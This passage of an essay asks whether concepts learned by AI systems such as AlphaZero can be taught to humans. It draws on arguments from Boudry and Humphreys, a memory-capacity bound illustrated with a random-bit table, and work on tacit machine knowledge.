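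In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) imagine alien scientists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have concluded that human brains, having evolved among slow, medium-sized objects, could never work with curved space-time. Human brains have changed little since then, yet physicists now do so routinely. Boudry and colleagues therefore want anyone who declares a problem permanently mysterious to show that no combination of writing, mathematics, computers and collaboration could help.

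That standard is hard to meet because nobody can list the tools that people will invent. The historical record also makes optimism look better supported than it is, because it consists of ideas that people eventually grasped and would hold no trace of any they couldn't.

Machines could reveal such concepts for the first time. Ophthalmologists understand the question of whether a retina belongs to a man or a woman, but a network predicts the answer far better than they can. If people never learned to match the network, the retina might come close to the example Dennett asked for. It is only a candidate so far, because a 15-minute lesson has already brought people about a third of the way to the network's performance.

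People may be able to apply a concept that they can never picture. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn confuses having a true theory with having an intuitive grasp of it. Physicists make accurate predictions with quantum mechanics although many of them find it baffling. Boudry and colleagues give the example of a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Mathematicians can work out that it has 16 corners without being able to picture it. Transfer requires only that a person can apply the concept, so a machine concept could be transferred and still feel strange.

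The feeling may also fade with practice. Boudry and colleagues describe experienced physicists who sense that a result in quantum mechanics is wrong before they can say why. Boudry and colleagues expect progress to get gradually harder as human understanding nears its limits, rather than stop suddenly.

### Humphreys and the steps that nobody can follow

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) makes a different argument, based on calculations that people already depend on. He calls a process epistemically opaque to someone who does not know all the steps that matter for justifying its result, and essentially opaque if that person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. He argues that large computer simulations are essentially opaque because no person or group could follow every step.

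Humphreys also objects to philosophers who ask only what is possible in principle. A weather model that takes a million years to run is useless for forecasting, even if its equations are correct. This is a good reply to Deutsch's appeal to universality, since a learner also has limited time to answer.

Unlike McGinn, Humphreys gives plenty of examples, but they are of opaque calculations, not untransferable concepts. He quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer tracking every molecule in a glass of water and producing a huge amount of tape in which nobody could recognise temperature or turbulence. Yet people understand temperature and use the concept without following a single molecule. To show that one of AlphaZero's concepts is untransferable, one would have to show both that nobody can follow the network's arithmetic and that the concept has no usable summary like temperature.

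Humphreys accepts that the link between a model and its application would stop being opaque if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that now require a simulation. *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* goes further and blames the opacity of simulations on poor software engineering. This argument is weaker for trained networks, because no engineer wrote their parameters and tidier code would not explain them. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in machine learning does not come from the person's limits at all, in which case a more intelligent student would face the same obstacle.

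### A limit that applies to every teaching method

Memory provides the kind of proof that McGinn's argument lacks. The rate-distortion function R(D) gives the fewest bits per case that keep the average loss at D. For n independent cases and a learner who can store C bits, no teaching method can reach a loss of D if

n × R(D) > C

The result covers every teaching method. Whether the teacher uses rules, pictures or conversation, the learner finishes in some memory state, and C bits of memory allow at most 2^C different states. The learner's later unaided answers depend only on that state and the question, so they cannot carry more than C bits of information about what the teacher knew.

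Suppose that a machine stores 10^10 random bits, each of which answers one yes-or-no question. A person has the generous career budget of 3.6 × 10^8 bits, enough for 3.6 percent of the table. How many answers they get right depends on how they use that memory:

| Use of memory | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Memorise 3.6 percent of the table and guess the rest | 52% |
| Divide the table into blocks of 29 and remember the more common answer in each | 57% |
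| Ideal coding | 61% |

The first figure is 0.036 + 0.964 × 0.5 = 0.518. The second method does better because each stored bit improves the odds on 29 questions instead of settling one. The last figure comes from solving 1 − H(D) = 0.036, which gives a loss D of about 0.389, so no teacher could expect to get this learner beyond 61 percent. Reaching 90 percent would take about 5.3 × 10^9 bits, nearly 15 times the budget.

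The table could be useful, for example if each bit showed which of two keys opened a particular lock. So there can be useful knowledge that no teaching method could give a person with this budget. But the table is not a concept, because it can't be used to predict which key opens a lock that the machine has never recorded.

A small change turns it into one. Suppose each question asks whether a random selection of the 10^10 bits contains an odd number of 1s. A machine with the table can answer a practically endless supply of new questions. A person who has memorised 3.6 percent of the bits does no better than chance, because nearly every selection includes bits they don't know, and a single unknown bit makes both answers equally likely. Cleverer coding doesn't help. However the person uses the same amount of memory, their expected score stays almost exactly at 50 percent, so a partial lesson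 is worthless in this case.

### Why the proof does not condemn any real concept

These examples are untransferable because they contain only random bits. AlphaZero's concepts came from training on a game with simple rules and a lot of regularity, so they may not be like the table.

To apply the proof to a real concept, researchers would need to show that every adequate description of it is too long, and they have no general way to do that. Failing to find a short description doesn't prove that none exists, and even a very long first version can later be shortened, as the Riemann proof was.

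The size of a whole network is also a poor guide to the size of its individual concepts. Suppose that 10^10 bits of knowledge consist of ten million separate concepts of 1,000 bits each. A person with the same budget could learn any 360,000 of them, so no concept would be untransferable even though the person could not learn them all.

### What failed lessons can show

Experiments can't easily supply the missing proof that a concept is untransferable. The proof would have to rule out every possible teaching method, including ones nobody has invented, while a failed lesson tests one method on particular students for a limited time. Trimbach and Littman's algorithms show how much the method can matter.

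Repeated failures are still evidence. Suppose that a researcher initially gives a concept a 50 percent chance of being teachable, and thinks that a sensible lesson would work 30 percent of the time if it is. After five failures, the chance that it is teachable falls to about 14 percent:

0.7^5 / (0.7^5 + 1) = 0.14

The calculation assumes that the lessons fail independently. If all five used the same badly extracted concept, or showed chess positions without explanation, the last four failures would add little evidence. Failures of five different methods would be much stronger evidence, though still not proof.

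Deutsch told Patel that anyone who claims something is impossible must explain why, since otherwise the same claim could be made about anything. The memory argument is such an explanation for the random table. Nobody has a comparable explanation for the five AlphaZero concepts on which the grandmasters failed to improve, and a single person who applied one of those concepts to enough new positions would show that it can be transferred.

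### Ways of moving the limit

All these limits depend on who the learner is and what help they have, and external aids make the biggest difference. The table of 10^10 bits takes up 1.25 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Anyone with the card could look up every answer without having learned any of the machine's knowledge.

Dennett doubts that unaided brains could grasp even long division, let alone calculus. But someone dividing on paper still chooses each step, and the paper only holds the results. A practical test of whether the person has the knowledge, rather than the aid, is whether the aid contained the answers before the person started work. A chess tablebase did, a blank sheet did not, and a book of rules falls somewhere in between. Aids that did not contain the answers mostly help with knowledge that a person can learn but not apply in their head.

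People can overcome the limits of individual memory by specialising. Twenty-eight people, each with a career's budget, could memorise the entire random table between them. In the version with odd and even selections, each person could count the 1s in their own share and report only whether the count was odd. Combining the 28 reports would always give the right answer, although any one person alone would do no better than a coin toss.

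Answering a question would still take too long. At one entry per second, each member would have to count day and night for more than five years to answer just one. A million people dividing the table among them could do it in about an hour and a half. A community that can store knowledge may therefore still be too small to use it in a reasonable time.

Communities can also fail to put together what their members know. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes how, in 1986, Don Swanson connected separate research on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. No publication had linked fish oil to the syndrome directly, because nobody could read all the relevant papers. The link had been hard to find, but anyone could learn it from a sentence once Swanson had stated it.

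Longer training raises the limit too, but with diminishing returns. Doubling the learner's study from 10,000 to 20,000 hours would raise the best possible score on the random table from 61 to 66 percent. Someone who studied for 16 hours a day and forgot nothing would need nearly 48 years to learn the whole table, which is longer than an ordinary career but technically within a lifetime. A table 100 times as long would take more than a lifetime to learn.

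New notation has sometimes helped people more than extra years of study. A child who knows the products of single digits can use Arabic numerals to multiply numbers of any length on paper. In the 17th century, Bonaventura Cavalieri worked out the area under y = x^n one power at a time, up to the ninth. Calculus covers every positive power with a single rule, which replaces x^n with x^(n+1)/(n+1).

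Notation can also help when it leaves the content unchanged. Boudry and colleagues point out that physicists can describe quantum states with Wigner functions, which resemble ordinary probabilities except that they can be negative. Wigner functions give the same predictions as the standard version but a different picture, which may suggest other ways to approach a problem.

A new notation can't reduce how much a student must learn to know a random table, because any notation that made the table short would have to contain most of it, and the student would have to learn the notation first. Arabic numerals and calculus work because they use regularities in arithmetic and curves. If a machine concept has such regularities too, its description may be long only because we lack a good notation for it.

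### Tacit machine knowledge

People can also learn things that nobody has managed to describe. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", called such knowledge tacit. *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, 2026) calls what a trained system has learned but nobody can articulate "tacit machine knowledge". A craftsman's tacit skill spreads slowly, through contact with other people, but engineers can copy a model to thousands of computers without anyone understanding it.

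Their main example is Giuseppe, an AI system that the food company NotCo built to imitate animal products with plants. One of its early milk recipes contained dill, which turned the milk green. Another combined pineapple and cabbage, which no chef was likely to have tried. That combination went into a milk that reached American shops in 2020.

Chatterji and colleagues distinguish two ways people can gain such knowledge. In extraction, the machine produces something explicit, such as a recipe, that people can examine and test. In assimilation, people work with the machine's suggestions for so long that they begin to notice and expect different things.

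Extraction alone is not transfer, because a recipe for milk is a fact about one product, much as move 37 may be a fact about one position. It would be transfer if NotCo's chefs learned enough from Giuseppe to design better products without it. Chatterji and colleagues do not report testing this. A fairly simple test would be to give a new target, such as a plant-based cheese, to chefs who had worked with Giuseppe and to equally experienced chefs who had not. For now, the improvement of professional Go players in unfamiliar positions is better evidence that people can absorb a machine's judgement through practice.

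Scholars disagree about whether tacit knowledge could ever be written down. The sociologist Harry Collins argues that physics can fully explain how to ride a bicycle, but that riders cannot calculate fast enough to use the explanation. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) rejects this account, arguing that expert knowledge involves many continuous quantities that affect one another, and that no number of if-then rules can capture them even in principle.

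The argument gives good reason to expect short lists of rules to fail, but it doesn't show that nobody could write the knowledge down. Rules can approximate continuous quantities by dividing them into levels, though the number of rules grows very quickly with the number of quantities. Covering every combination of two quantities with ten levels each takes 100 rules, and covering 20 such quantities takes 10^20. Equations can describe the same relationships exactly in far less space, and a network's parameters are already a complete written description of what it computes.

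Some philosophers define tacit knowledge in a way that makes it describable. Under Martin Davies's definition, a system has tacit knowledge if its internal structure plays a systematic causal role and an outsider could say what that structure means. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports Budding's argument that language models can have tacit knowledge in this sense, though Davies denied that neural networks qualify.

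Transfer does not depend on settling this dispute. Children learn to ride bicycles without equations, and people may likewise be able to learn a concept from thousands of examples with feedback, even if nobody can state it. Memory still limits how much they can learn this way, because the brain has to store skills too, but the career budget may be an underestimate for skills that people absorb unconsciously.
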